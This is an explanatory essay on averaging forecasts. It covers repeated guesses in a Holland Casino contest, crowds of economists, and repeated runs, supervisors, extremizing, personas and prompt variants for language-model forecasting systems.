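Two guesses per person can't show where the gains from averaging end. The best data on this come from Holland Casino, a Dutch state-owned chain. In the last seven weeks of 2013, 2014 and 2015, every visitor received a code to enter a contest to guess how many small objects filled a transparent container shaped like a champagne glass. The true numbers were 12,564, 23,363 and 22,186. The closest guess won €100,000 or a share of it, and every winner guessed the exact number. Van Dolder and van den Assem analyzed all the entries in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (2018), about 1.2 million guesses in total from roughly 160,000 players a year.

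Some guesses were so large that the ordinary mean was 4.5 to 10 times the true number. It was more accurate than only 10–14% of the individual guesses. The researchers therefore used a logarithmic scale, on which guessing half the true number is as bad as guessing double. On this scale, a typical first guess was off by a factor of about six.

Around 60,000 players a year guessed more than once. In 2013 their mean squared error on the logarithmic scale was 3.12 for the first guess, 2.73 for the second and 2.47 for the average of the two. Averaging therefore reduced the error by 21% relative to the first guess, but by less than 10% relative to the second. Players evidently improved between guesses, perhaps by talking to other people, so part of the 21% comes from that improvement. Results in the other two years were similar.

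Van Dolder and van den Assem then calculated how many different people, guessing once each, would match the accuracy of one person's averaged guesses. This number can be fractional. They calculated it with the guesses in their original order, and again in random order to remove the effect of learning.

| Guesses by one person | Equivalent number of people, original order | Equivalent number of people, random order |
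|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.44–1.66 | 1.34–1.41 |
| 10 | 1.63–1.96 | 1.43–1.49 |
| Endless | 1.59–2.06 | 1.46–1.57 |

The ranges cover the three years and different groups of players. One range for endless guesses starts lower than the range for ten because the range for ten includes only players who guessed at least ten times. In every year, ten guesses by one person were worth less than one guess each by two people.

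### Estimating the limit for endless guesses

Nobody guessed endlessly, so the last row of the table is an extrapolation. For players with at least five or ten guesses, the researchers calculated the mean squared error of the average of the first guess, the first two, the first three and so on. They fitted this curve, where t is the number of guesses:

mean squared error = a/t + b

As t grows, a/t shrinks towards zero, so b is the estimated error from averaging endless guesses by one person. The error from averaging one guess each from T different people is the squared error of the whole crowd's average plus the variance of individual guesses divided by T. The equivalent number of people is the T that makes this second error equal to b.

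A simple model of the errors explains why the number is so low. Each guess has an error with three parts:

error = μ + u + v

Here μ is the error of the whole crowd's average, u is the person's own lasting error relative to the crowd, and v is noise that changes with every guess. If u has variance τ² and v has variance σ², the expected squared errors are:

- t guesses by one person: μ² + τ² + σ²/t
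- one guess each by T people: μ² + (τ² + σ²)/T

As the number of guesses by one person grows without limit, σ²/t goes to zero. Setting the two expressions equal and canceling μ² then gives T = 1 + σ²/τ². This is the same limit, 1/ρ, as for the effective number of forecasters, except that here ρ is the correlation between one person's errors measured from the crowd's average rather than from the truth.

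The random-order estimates of 1.46–1.57 imply that τ² is about twice σ². Averaging endless guesses from one person would therefore remove about a third of the variance, less than the half removed by averaging one guess from each of two people.

The delay between guesses mattered more here than in the laboratory. When players entered two guesses at the same time, the correlation between them was above 0.8, and averaging them reduced the squared error by 16–18% compared with the average squared error of the two guesses. For guesses more than five weeks apart, the correlation was about 0.5 and the reduction about 30%. Players chose their own timing, though, so those who waited may have differed in other ways.

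The researchers also fitted a version of the model in which part of the similarity between guesses fades with time. This part halved about every eight days. Once it had faded completely, unlimited guesses from one person would be worth 1.75–1.99 people. A player in a hurry did better to guess more often than to wait, since five guesses made within about half a day of each other were at least roughly as good as two guesses more than six days apart.

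The crowd's own error, μ, cancels out of all these comparisons, but it was large. The geometric mean of all the guesses was 19% too low in 2013, 32% too low in 2014 and 86% too high in 2015. In 2015 there were over 400,000 guesses, and their mean was more accurate than only about half of them.

Van Dolder and van den Assem expect that in most other settings, one person's repeated guesses would do even worse relative to different people's guesses. At the casino, everyone looked at the same container, so people differed only in how they saw it, how good they were at geometry and how well they understood the task. People forecasting elections or wars may also differ in what they have read.

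### What a crowd of forecasters gains

Every quarter, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia asks a panel of economists to forecast indicators such as unemployment and GDP for the current quarter and the next four. Each combination of indicator, survey and quarter can be treated as a small contest, with 35 participants on average. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) compares the crowd with its members in 15,455 of these contests, which run up to 2020:

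| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Winner of each contest | 15% |
| Crowd (mean or median) | about 20% |
| Randomly chosen economist | about 22% |
| ARIMA, a standard statistical method | 31% |

Nobody could have achieved the 15% by picking a good economist in advance, because the winner changes from contest to contest and is only known afterwards. The crowd's accuracy also varied widely. It was within 5% of the true value in 58% of contests but off by more than 100% in about 3%, and those few raise the average error a lot.

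Still, an improvement from 22% to 20% is small for a crowd of 35. If the economists' errors were independent and centered on zero, averaging 35 forecasts should divide the typical error by about six, to less than 4%. The actual improvement is about what we would expect from averaging only 1.2 independent forecasters. This estimate is rough, and the shared error behind it includes surprises that no economist could have foreseen.

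Sandro Reia and José Fontanari reached a similar conclusion in *Wisdom of crowds*, using 8,650 forecasts from the same survey. The mean forecast beat every economist in 1.7% of cases and most of them in 66.8%. In one case, 85% of the 39 participants beat the mean because four very inaccurate forecasts pulled it away from the true value. The researchers also simulated economists whose forecasts varied as much as the real ones but were centered on the true value. The mean of the simulated forecasts beat every simulated economist in 16.3% of cases and most of them in 99.8%. The researchers attribute the crowd's reputation for wisdom to selective attention, since people remember the successes.

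*Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)* reports a better result for the crowd from a 500-person forecasting tournament, whose questions included whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The combined forecast scored better than 84% of individuals. The combined forecast of the superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, also beat individual superforecasters.

However, the 84% and the 66.8% are not directly comparable, because the tournament ranked people on a whole set of questions, while the economists' figures concern one quantity at a time. On a single question, many people can beat the crowd by luck, just as six of the ten Discord runs beat their own average. Few will be as lucky on the next forty questions, so the crowd's rank tends to rise with the number of questions. The crowd may still be only modestly more accurate than a typical member.

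The advantage also varies by subject. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* describes an experiment with 1,000 questions in 50 fields and nearly 2,000 participants. The crowd did better than its average member across all the questions, but the results differed substantially across fields. In the smaller experiments with laypeople that Reia and Fontanari revisited, the chance that a random participant beat the crowd ranged from 15% when estimating the length of a paper strip to 38% when estimating the number of pages in a book.

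### Why people make the same mistakes

Economists can make the same mistakes without seeing each other's forecasts. They read the same official statistics and much of the same commentary, and many learned similar methods, which in Broomell and Budescu's model is enough to make their opinions correlate. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* nevertheless assumes that forecasts in the Philadelphia survey are independent, because the economists don't see each other's forecasts before submitting their own.

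Reia and Fontanari tested whether the economists' errors could plausibly be canceling out. For each forecast, they calculated how likely an error as large as the crowd's would be if the members' forecasts were independent and centered on the true value. The probability was below 5% in 85% of cases, so they conclude that many of the forecasts were biased. That may overstate the economists' faults, because the test can't distinguish a mistaken assumption the economists shared from bad luck that affected them all. If an unexpected recession begins after the survey closes, every forecast will be too high, however sensibly each economist reasoned.

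People can also share a bias without sharing any news. They tend to compress large numbers when they perceive them, which is one reason the casino players' guesses were so skewed. A passing remark can bias a whole group too. Reia and Fontanari describe how a group that hears the number 400 before guessing how many candies are in a jar gives a very different average from a group that hears 800.

People copy each other too. In 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues found that when participants saw other people's estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's average did not become more accurate. The closer agreement makes the crowd look more certain than before. Even without copying, people who know each other tend to have heard the same things, and *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* warns that averaging with friends may therefore help less than averaging with strangers.

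### Repeated guesses and repeated runs

A person guessing again usually remembers the first guess, which may be why guesses made close together are so alike. A fresh run of a model has no access to earlier runs, so waiting three weeks between runs achieves nothing unless the model can search and the news has changed. The best human comparison is therefore the casino estimate for endless delays, 1.75–1.99 people. (Asking for a second opinion within the same conversation is different. The first answer is then part of the model's input, much as the Basel students had theirs in front of them.)

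People also learn between guesses, as the casino players did. A model's fresh runs all start from the same learned parameters, so the tenth forecast is on average no more accurate than the first, and any gain from combining them comes from averaging alone.

The formula 1 + σ²/τ² also applies to models, where σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and τ is the standard deviation between different models' long-run means. The result need not match the one for people guessing at a jar, and it may well be lower. In Vul and Pashler's immediate group, a person's two guesses typically differed by about 19 percentage points, partly because the instructions asked for a different second guess. Two runs of GPT-5.4 in the Polymarket test typically differed by about 6 points, though the questions were very different. Suppose, purely for illustration, that different models' long-run means on such questions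 had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Averaging endless runs of GPT-5.4 would then be about as accurate as averaging one run each from 1.17 different models, all as noisy as GPT-5.4. Raising the temperature would bring this number closer to the human one, but only by making each run less accurate.

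## Ten runs of one forecasting system

Alur and colleagues, who built Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster, ran it many times on the same questions and scored its steps separately, so these quantities can be estimated for a real system instead of assumed. Their results date from November 2025 and mostly come from o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

### How the AIA Forecaster works

For each question, the system starts ten runs of the same model. Each run researches the question without access to the others' findings, then produces a written argument and a probability.

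Another copy of the model, the supervisor, then reads the ten arguments and looks for points where they conflict, such as how often similar events have happened. It searches for information that could settle them, writes a new forecast and rates its confidence in the change as high, medium or low. The system uses the new forecast if that confidence is high, and the mean of the ten original forecasts otherwise. Finally, a formula moves the result further from 50%.

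Search improved the system's score by 0.009 on 498 ForecastBench questions, about twice as much as averaging did on the same questions. Before the supervisor and the final formula were applied, the system scored 0.1230 without search, 0.1174 when the model had to write three queries in advance, and 0.1140 when it could choose each search after seeing the results of the last.

### From one run to fifteen

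Alur and colleagues tested how the score changes with the number of runs, using 322 markets on politics, economics and technology from a prediction-market platform. They asked each market's question as of five different dates, which gave 1,610 questions. They collected 50 forecasts per question, repeatedly drew between 1 and 15 of them at random, and scored the mean. The Brier score fell sharply between one run and five, and only a little more between five and fifteen. This is the expected pattern if averaging only removes run-to-run variance, since averaging five runs removes 80% of it and averaging fifteen removes 93%. The researchers chose ten runs as a cautious standard.

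On the 498 ForecastBench questions, one randomly chosen run per question scored 0.1182 and the mean of all ten runs scored 0.1140, an improvement of about 3.6%. The median scored 0.1138 and a trimmed mean 0.1142, so the choice among the three made little difference.

Alur and colleagues don't report the run-to-run variance, but the first two scores give a rough estimate. The expected score of one run includes the whole variance, and that of a ten-run mean includes a tenth of it. The difference of 0.0042 is therefore nine tenths of the variance, so the variance is about 0.0047. Subtracting this from the single-run score of 0.1182 gives an expected score of about 0.1135 for the mean of infinitely many runs, only about 0.0005 lower than for ten.

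A variance of 0.0047 corresponds to a standard deviation of nearly 0.07, against 0.041 for GPT-5.4 in the more structured Polymarket test.

The floor of 0.1135 includes both chance in the outcomes and the error that all the runs share. The two can't be separated using these scores alone, but a later result gives a rough upper limit on chance. The same ten-run means scored 0.1076 after the final formula was applied. Chance in the outcomes sets the lowest score any forecaster can expect, so unless the system was lucky on these 498 questions, chance accounts for at most about 0.108 of the floor. At least about 0.006 is therefore shared error, which is more than the run-to-run variance of a single run.

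These estimates depend on the single-run baseline, which is 0.1182 in the comparison of averages but 0.1199 in the comparison of supervisors. Using 0.1199 raises the estimated variance to 0.0066 but barely changes the floor, which becomes 0.1133. The difference between the baselines may be luck. Scoring one random run per question is noisy, and on 498 questions the score would typically land about 0.002 above or below its expected value. The gain from averaging is therefore quite uncertain, while the floor is much less so.

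### Asking a model to combine the runs

A mean uses only the probabilities from the ten runs. A model could plausibly do better by reading the arguments and judging which are strongest, so Alur and colleagues tried three versions of this. The table lists their scores with the others on the same 498 questions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 or 0.1199 |
| Supervisor picks one of the ten forecasts | 0.1191 |
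| Supervisor reads the ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor reads the ten and searches again | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten, moved away from 50% | 0.1076 |

The supervisor that had to pick a run did about as well as a random choice. Any single pick keeps that run's own noise, so the supervisor would have to be good at recognizing the best run to make up for it. The version that could write its own forecast, but not search, also did worse than the plain mean. The researchers read its reasoning and found that it tended to put too much weight on outliers.

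Only the supervisor that searched again beat the mean, by 0.0015. Unlike the other two, it had access to new evidence, and the system kept the mean unless this supervisor was highly confident. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. The supervisor rarely found something that all the runs had missed, and its forecast was better than all ten of theirs on only 3.8% of the questions.

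The gain may also be unreliable. The complete system scored 0.1076 on these questions, the same as the plain mean with the final formula and no supervisor. On the 1,610 market questions, the complete system scored 0.1258, while a separate test of o3 without the supervisor scored 0.1242. That test was meant to compare base models, and its runs may have differed in other ways, but its result does not support adding a supervisor.

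Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried a similar supervisor with a different forecasting system on ForecastBench questions. The supervisor had the arguments from all the runs but not their probabilities, and it could search to resolve disagreements. In preliminary tests it did worse than the simple mean. Murphy's main experiments, which used a newer model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, did show gains from averaging up to five runs.

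### Moving the average away from 50%

The largest improvement in the table comes from the last step, which needs neither new runs nor new evidence. Extremizing means moving a combined forecast away from 50% and towards 0 or 1. Alur and colleagues used this formula, where p is the forecast and d is a factor that sets how far it moves:

extremized forecast = p^d / (p^d + (1−p)^d)

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Extremizing raises the odds to the power d, which is the same as multiplying their logarithm by d. Setting d to 1 changes nothing, and a forecast of 50% stays at 50% whatever d is. The researchers set d to √3, about 1.73. A forecast of 70% has odds of 2.33. Raised to the power 1.73, these become 4.34, which is a probability of about 81%.

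Changing a forecast from 0.70 to 0.81 lowers the expected Brier score only if events with a forecast of 0.70 happen more than about 76% of the time, because the midpoint between the two forecasts is about 0.76. The change also raises the penalty when the forecast is wrong. In the Discord example, the average of 0.15 would become 0.047. Since Discord did not announce an IPO, this would lower the Brier score from 0.0225 to 0.0022, but if it had, the score would have risen from 0.72 to 0.91.

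On the ForecastBench questions, the formula lowered the ten-run mean's score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. This improvement of 0.0064 is larger than the 0.0042 gained by averaging ten runs. Forecasts between 0.2 and 0.4 and between 0.6 and 0.8 improved the most. Forecasts close to 0 or 1 had little room to improve, and the formula hardly changed those near 0.5.

The researchers took the factor from earlier theoretical work to avoid tuning it to their own test. When they fitted the correction to all the ForecastBench questions except the one being scored, the result was slightly better, at 0.1071. Fitting it to an older set of forecasting questions gave 0.1104, which is still better than no correction but loses almost half of the gain. A correction that suits one set of questions can therefore be noticeably wrong for another.

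Extremizing also makes averaging more useful for some questions. Near 50%, the formula multiplies small differences between forecasts by √3, which triples their variance. A single run's variance would rise from 0.0047 to about 0.014, and the variance left in a ten-run mean would rise from 0.0005 to 0.0014. Someone who plans to extremize forecasts near 50% therefore has more reason to average first. There is less reason to do so for forecasts above about 76% or below about 24%, because the formula shrinks differences in those ranges.

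### Different information or too much caution

There are two main arguments for extremizing, and only one of them fits repeated runs of one model well.

First, forecasters may hold different information. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies a forecast of 0.70. If the two pieces are independent given the outcome, someone who knew both would multiply the odds, 2.33 × 2.33, to get 5.44, a probability of about 0.84. The average of the two forecasts is 0.70, which is too cautious. If both people had instead read the same article, they would have only one piece of evidence between them, and 0.70 would be right.

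The factor √3 comes from Neyman and Roughgarden (2021). In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, they looked for an averaging rule that works well even when someone chooses the experts' information to make the rule do badly. They assumed that each expert's information adds less once the others' is known, a condition they define formally and call projective substitutes. Under that assumption, extremizing the average by a suitable factor gives a better guarantee than averaging alone. The factor grows with the number of experts and approaches √3, but for ten experts it is only about 1.62.

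In their analysis, it is best to extremize a lot when the experts' signals are independent and not at all when they are fully correlated, which is the case most like ten runs of one model. Runs that search separately fall somewhere in between, but they share the model's training and often find the same articles, so this argument supports a much smaller factor for them.

Another mismatch is that Neyman and Roughgarden's method moves the average away from the prior, the probability the experts would give before seeing their own evidence, while Bridgewater's formula always moves forecasts away from 50%. These can be opposite directions. Suppose only 5% of companies like Discord announce an IPO in a given period. Moving a forecast of 0.15 away from 0.05 by a factor of √3 gives about 0.22, while Bridgewater's formula gives 0.047. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman's thesis, stresses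 that the method's guarantee is better than any method could achieve without knowing the prior.

The argument from different information is stronger for people. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar argue in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* that people's forecasts often differ more because of what they know and how they think than because of random noise. Their model therefore gives forecasters partly overlapping sources of information.

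The second argument is that language models hedge. According to Alur and colleagues, they tend to give forecasts that are too close to 50%, probably because they are trained to behave like careful assistants. If every run hedges in the same way, averaging the runs doesn't remove the error, but a formula that moves every forecast away from 50% can reduce it.

In one of the researchers' examples, the question was whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for about 14 years. The model calculated that such a record had about a 0.13% chance of being broken in any week, which implies a more than 99% chance of surviving the month. It then lowered its answer to allow for a series of unlikely problems, including a possible quirk in how Wikipedia was updated, and ended at 97%, which extremizing raises to 99.8%.

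The other example is weaker. The model gave a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month, and it did. But the model had found that the index rose in about 61% of months, so 60% may have been a sensible forecast. A single outcome can't show that a forecast was too cautious. The improvement across 498 questions is much better evidence.

A comparison with people also points towards hedging. The researchers applied the same formula to the median forecasts of superforecasters on these questions, and the best factor in hindsight was 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the AIA Forecaster. If different information were the main reason to extremize, ten runs of one model should have needed a smaller factor than a group of people.

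Random noise could be another reason extremizing helped. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, point out that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. If the right answer is 0.97, a forecast can be at most 0.03 too high but up to 0.97 too low, so random errors pull the mean towards 50%. This could easily happen with runs of one model, but it doesn't affect the median. The median of the ten runs scored only 0.0002 better than the mean, so this kind of noise seems to explain very little of the 0.0064 gain from extremizing.

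The right correction depends on the model because some models hedge more than others. Murphy tested a fitted version of the formula on Gemini 3.1 Pro and found no clear overall gain, although preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5 showed a small one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which answered 0 or 100 for most of Fezzi's cancer trials, needed a correction in the opposite direction. A factor that suited o3 in 2025 is therefore a poor default for a different model, and it is safest to check the factor against that model's own past forecasts.

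### Running Claude Opus 4.6 twice

FutureSearch's 2026 blog post *Run agents twice for fun and profit* recommends repeating runs as a crude but effective way to get better answers from AI systems that search the web. Its evidence comes from BTF-2, a set of automatically generated questions that date from October 2025 and resolved by the end of December. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests in detail. Every run searched a frozen collection of about 15 million documents instead of the live web, so differences between runs can't come from changes in the news.

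| Forecast on 1,367 questions | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, first run | 0.130 | $0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, second run | 0.130 | $0.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | $0.30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | $0.24 |
| Mean of these four | 0.125 | $1.64 |

The post's headline is about running an agent twice, but its improved score of 0.125 comes from averaging all four forecasts, including those from Gemini and GPT, so it doesn't show the effect of running Opus twice. Liptay and colleagues report the same four-forecast average but give no score for the average of the two Opus runs.

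Another of their experiments, which ran Opus 4.6 eight times on 200 difficult questions, allows a rough guess. The standard deviation between runs averaged 0.08 per question. If the runs varied that much on all 1,367 questions, averaging two Opus runs would give a score of about 0.127, and averaging four would give about 0.125. But the researchers chose the 200 questions partly because an earlier model's runs disagreed on them, so the variation on ordinary questions is probably smaller. If it were as small as GPT-5.4's in the Polymarket test, averaging either two or four runs would give a score of about 0.129.

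So four runs of Opus might have matched the mixed group or achieved only a small part of its gain. A fair test would score four Opus runs alongside the mixture. Four Opus runs would cost $2.20 per question, which is more than the mixture costs. Adding two clearly less accurate models didn't spoil the mixture's average.

FutureSearch built a more accurate forecaster, which scored 0.119 and cost $1.68 per question. Its methods include averaging several runs, forecasting related questions and correcting for known biases, so its score doesn't isolate the effect of averaging runs either. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that the forecaster may be overfitted to these questions.

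The eight-run experiment is more informative about what repetition leaves in place. The researchers counted how many of the eight runs were on the right side of 50%:

| Runs on the right side | Questions |
|---|---|
| None | 89 |
| 1–3 | 36 |
| 4 | 5 |
| 5–7 | 34 |
| All 8 | 36 |

On 89 of the 200 questions, all eight runs were on the wrong side, so their average was too. Judging by the table, a run was right between 32% and 41% of the time. If runs were right or wrong independently of each other and of the question, all eight would have been wrong on fewer than ten questions. A majority vote wouldn't have helped on the remaining questions either, because where the runs split unevenly, the majority was right 34 times and wrong 36 times.

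These numbers overstate the problem because the researchers picked questions on which another model had already done badly. A forecast can also fall on the wrong side of 50% without being a mistake. If an event has a 20% chance, eight forecasts of 20% are all accurate, but all fall on the wrong side if it happens. The documents may also have lacked some crucial fact. Liptay and colleagues say they can't tell these explanations apart.

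### What a second search can find

Separate searches can produce new information, as one BTF-2 question shows. The question, dated October 15, 2025, was whether Brazil's lower house would approve a long-delayed bill on recycling and reuse by the end of the year. In the first run, Opus made 17 searches, all about bill numbers and procedure. It found that the house had repeatedly scheduled the bill without voting on it, and gave approval a 30% probability.

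The second run happened to use a broader search, which showed that Brazil was about to host COP30, the United Nations climate summit. Hosting the summit gave the government a strong reason to get an environmental law passed quickly. The house approved the bill on October 29, twelve days before the summit opened.

FutureSearch's post presents this as a success for running an agent twice. But Liptay and colleagues explain that the second run gave only 35% because it heavily discounted what it had found about the summit. The average of the two forecasts, 32.5%, has a Brier score of 0.456. The first run scored 0.490 and the second 0.423, so averaging the forecasts improved on the runs' mean score by less than 0.001. FutureSearch's more accurate forecaster, which treated the summit as a powerful incentive, gave 70% and scored 0.09.

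The second search found the summit, but averaging forecasts doesn't change how much weight each run gives its evidence. Someone who read both reports could have noticed the summit and asked why it counted for so little. This is the best argument for a supervisor, although results for supervisors have been mixed.

Often a second run finds nothing new. Another question asked whether Nigeria's university lecturers would begin a new nationwide strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. Two Opus runs gave 72% and 75%, and no such strike took place. The first run had relied on the union president's threat that the next strike would be total, and dropped the president's own qualification that the union would meet before deciding. A person might take the close agreement between the two runs as reassurance, although it only showed that the model made the same mistake twice. (The researchers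 chose this example from cases in which both runs erred, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.)

Murphy describes a case in which the runs did disagree. The question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025, after President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. Five runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro made different searches, and their final forecasts had a mean of 0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.20. One run accounted for the site's use of fixed map images, which someone would have to redraw by hand, and gave 0.28. The other four did not. The site didn't make the change in time, and the average forecast scored 0.325, which was better than a typical run but far worse than the 0.078 scored by the run that gave 0.28.

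Making each run more reliable may be better than averaging unreliable ones. Murphy's system requires the model to keep structured notes as it searches, recording its current probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. On market questions, where the model also saw the market price, these notes reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's average standard deviation between runs from 0.094 to 0.030. By a rough calculation, a single run with notes has about half the run-to-run variance of an average of five runs without them.

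The notes also reduced errors that remained after averaging. In Murphy's comparison of five-run averages, adding the notes lowered the Brier score on market questions from about 0.045 to 0.025. Gemini 3 Flash improved too, but GPT-5.4 did not, and its runs became slightly more variable. Murphy doesn't know why the models differ.

A more deliberate way to get different searches is to assign them. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have one copy of GPT-5.4 do some initial research and choose two to four angles, such as historical patterns, recent signs or reasons why the obvious answer might be wrong. A separate copy researches each angle, and a final copy compares the reports, searches again if necessary and gives an answer. The researchers compared this method with a majority vote over three or five runs of the same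 model.

The assigned searches did better than either vote on both question sets, 61 questions from the FutureX benchmark and 80 from Polymarket. On the Polymarket questions, they averaged 47 searches and page visits per question, against 51 for three repeated runs and 81 for five, so more research doesn't explain their advantage there.

The test is small, and the researchers ran each voting method only once. They scored chosen answers rather than probabilities, so the result can't be converted into a gain in Brier score. Their system also includes a final step that can read all the reports and search again, which a majority vote lacks. Separate angles probably helped, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from them.

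## Changing the prompt or the persona

An easier way to make runs differ is to keep the evidence the same and change only the instructions. In one run, a user might ask the model to start from how often similar events happen, and in another, to list reasons for and against. The user might also add a persona, a short description of someone for the model to play, such as an economist who studies inflation in the euro area. The user hopes that one model playing many parts will behave more like a crowd.

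### What a varied prompt can add

A new prompt may be better than the old one on most questions, in which case it makes sense to use it for every run. It may also make the forecasts more scattered, which doesn't help by itself. Or different prompts may err in different directions, which is the only case where a set of prompts resembles a crowd.

A small extension of the earlier formula separates these effects. Suppose each prompt has its own long-run mean forecast on a question. Let M be the average of these means over all the prompts someone might plausibly write, v their variance, and s the run-to-run standard deviation for any one prompt. The expected Brier scores are then:

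- n runs of one prompt picked at random: q(1−q) + (M−q)² + v + s²/n
- one run of each of n prompts picked at random: q(1−q) + (M−q)² + (v + s²)/n

In the earlier example, q is 0.30, M is 0.50 and s is 0.10. If the prompts' means have a standard deviation of 0.05, the expected score is 0.2535 for ten runs of one randomly chosen prompt and 0.2513 for one run of each of ten prompts.

Varying the prompt therefore protects against having picked a bad one. It does not reduce the 0.04 that comes from error shared by all the prompts. Someone who already knew a slightly better prompt, with a mean of 0.48 on this question, would get a better score, 0.2434, by running that prompt ten times.

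### Two thousand economists played by GPT-4o

Every quarter, the European Central Bank (ECB) asks a panel of professional forecasters about inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, had GPT-4o answer the same survey in the role of 2,368 experts. They covered 50 rounds, from early 2013 to the second quarter of 2025, and collected 118,400 simulated responses. The real panel averaged about 56 people per round.

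The personas came from PersonaHub, a public collection of about 370 million synthetic descriptions of experts. The researchers searched it for terms related to monetary policy and removed near-duplicates. They then had a smaller model keep only the personas that were connected to the euro area, engaged seriously with monetary policy and expressed no opinions. Each prompt contained one persona, the date of the round, the ECB's latest press release and recent economic data. For comparison, the researchers ran the prompt 100 times per round with no persona.

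The personas barely disagreed. The table gives the standard deviation of the forecasts in the median round, in percentage points.

| Forecast | Personas | Human panel |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation, current year | 0.030 | 0.164 |
| Inflation, next year | 0.041 | 0.243 |
| GDP growth, current year | 0.040 | 0.183 |
| GDP growth, next year | 0.048 | 0.257 |
| Unemployment, next year | 0.046 | 0.296 |
| Unemployment, long term | 0.024 | 0.582 |

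For most of these quantities, the middle half of the personas' forecasts were identical in a typical round. The prompt specified only one decimal place, which makes exact agreement more likely.

Averaging can't reduce error much when the forecasts disagree so little. For next year's inflation, the median persona forecast missed by an average of 0.95 percentage points in the rounds up to 2023, and the human panel's median missed by 1.00. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity implies that averaging the personas' forecasts would reduce the squared error by roughly 0.2%, compared with about 6% for the human panel.

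Removing the personas made no measurable difference to accuracy. The researchers compared the errors with and without personas for each combination of round, quantity and horizon. The average difference was 0.01 percentage points, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.31). So the personas neither improved the prompt nor added useful variety. They may not have added any spread at all. The researchers used a temperature of 1, which produces some variation anyway, and they don't report how much the runs without personas varied.

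This is good evidence about these personas but weaker evidence about personas in general. The filter removed personas with strong views, such as a technologist who distrusted central banks, whose forecasts might have erred in different directions. All the runs also had the same press release and data. According to the paper, the prompt also included the survey's own past medians, which would pull every run towards the same figures.

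Some of the outcomes may also have been in GPT-4o's training data, which ran to October 2023, since only the last six rounds are clearly later. But its forecasts of next year's inflation were off by almost a full percentage point, so it was probably not just reproducing memorized answers.

By contrast, Iadisernia and Camassa report that in an earlier replication of the equivalent American survey, forecasts became measurably less accurate without personas. The researchers had built these personas by hand from the real participants' education, employers and jobs. The personas may have improved the prompt without adding any useful disagreement among the forecasts.

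The choice of persona matters on some tasks. In *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025) gave seven personas to GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models and asked them to continue series of job-market figures. On quarterly job postings for 2024 and 2025, forecasts made with a general economic analyst persona had a mean squared error of 1,335, compared with 2,797 for an AI researcher persona. On annual postings, an HR manager persona did best, so a user would have trouble choosing the right persona in advance. A simple moving average was more accurate than all seven personas on the quarterly figures, with an error of 526.

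Osborn and colleagues also merged the general analyst with each of the other personas in a single prompt. None of the merged personas had a lower average error than the general analyst alone. But a merged persona produces one forecast, so this doesn't test whether averaging separate forecasts from different personas would help.

### Thirty-eight prompts, mostly with small effects

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* compared a plain request for a probability with 37 modified versions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B answered 100 ForecastBench questions at temperature zero, without any news articles. The questions resolved in December 2024, after the models' training cutoffs. The table shows how some of the modifications changed the Brier score, where a negative change is an improvement.

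| Added instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Repeat the question first | −0.006 |
| "This is very important to my career" | +0.004 |
| Give three answers by different reasoning and find the most consistent | +0.009 |
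| Start from a prior probability and update it (Bayesian reasoning) | +0.030 |
| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select the best | +0.033 |

In the main analysis, only the last two effects in the table were statistically significant, and both prompts made the forecasts worse. A simpler test, which ignored differences between questions and between models, also found small but reliable gains from three prompts, including the first two in the table.

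With the Bayesian prompt, forecasts were on average about 20 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request. More extreme forecasts are risky when a model has no news to go on. But that can't be the whole reason the Bayesian prompt made forecasts worse, because step-by-step reasoning also moved forecasts to about 17 points from 50% and, if anything, improved them.

Longer prompts did no better. In a second study, the researchers tested 18 of them, including combinations of the most promising short ones and prompts written by OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic tools. They added the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. The largest improvement was 0.009, and in the main analysis no improvement was statistically significant. Combining the first two instructions in the table gained only 0.004, less than either had gained alone in the first study.

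One long prompt, which a superforecaster had written for ForecastBench, worsened the score by 0.023. It asks the model for the odds of the event, then for the odds if certain related statements were true. But the same prompt had done reasonably well with news articles in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.140 with it, 0.143 with another superforecaster's prompt and 0.139 with a standard one. A prompt that does harm in one system may be fine in another, so anyone screening prompts needs to test them in the system that will use them.

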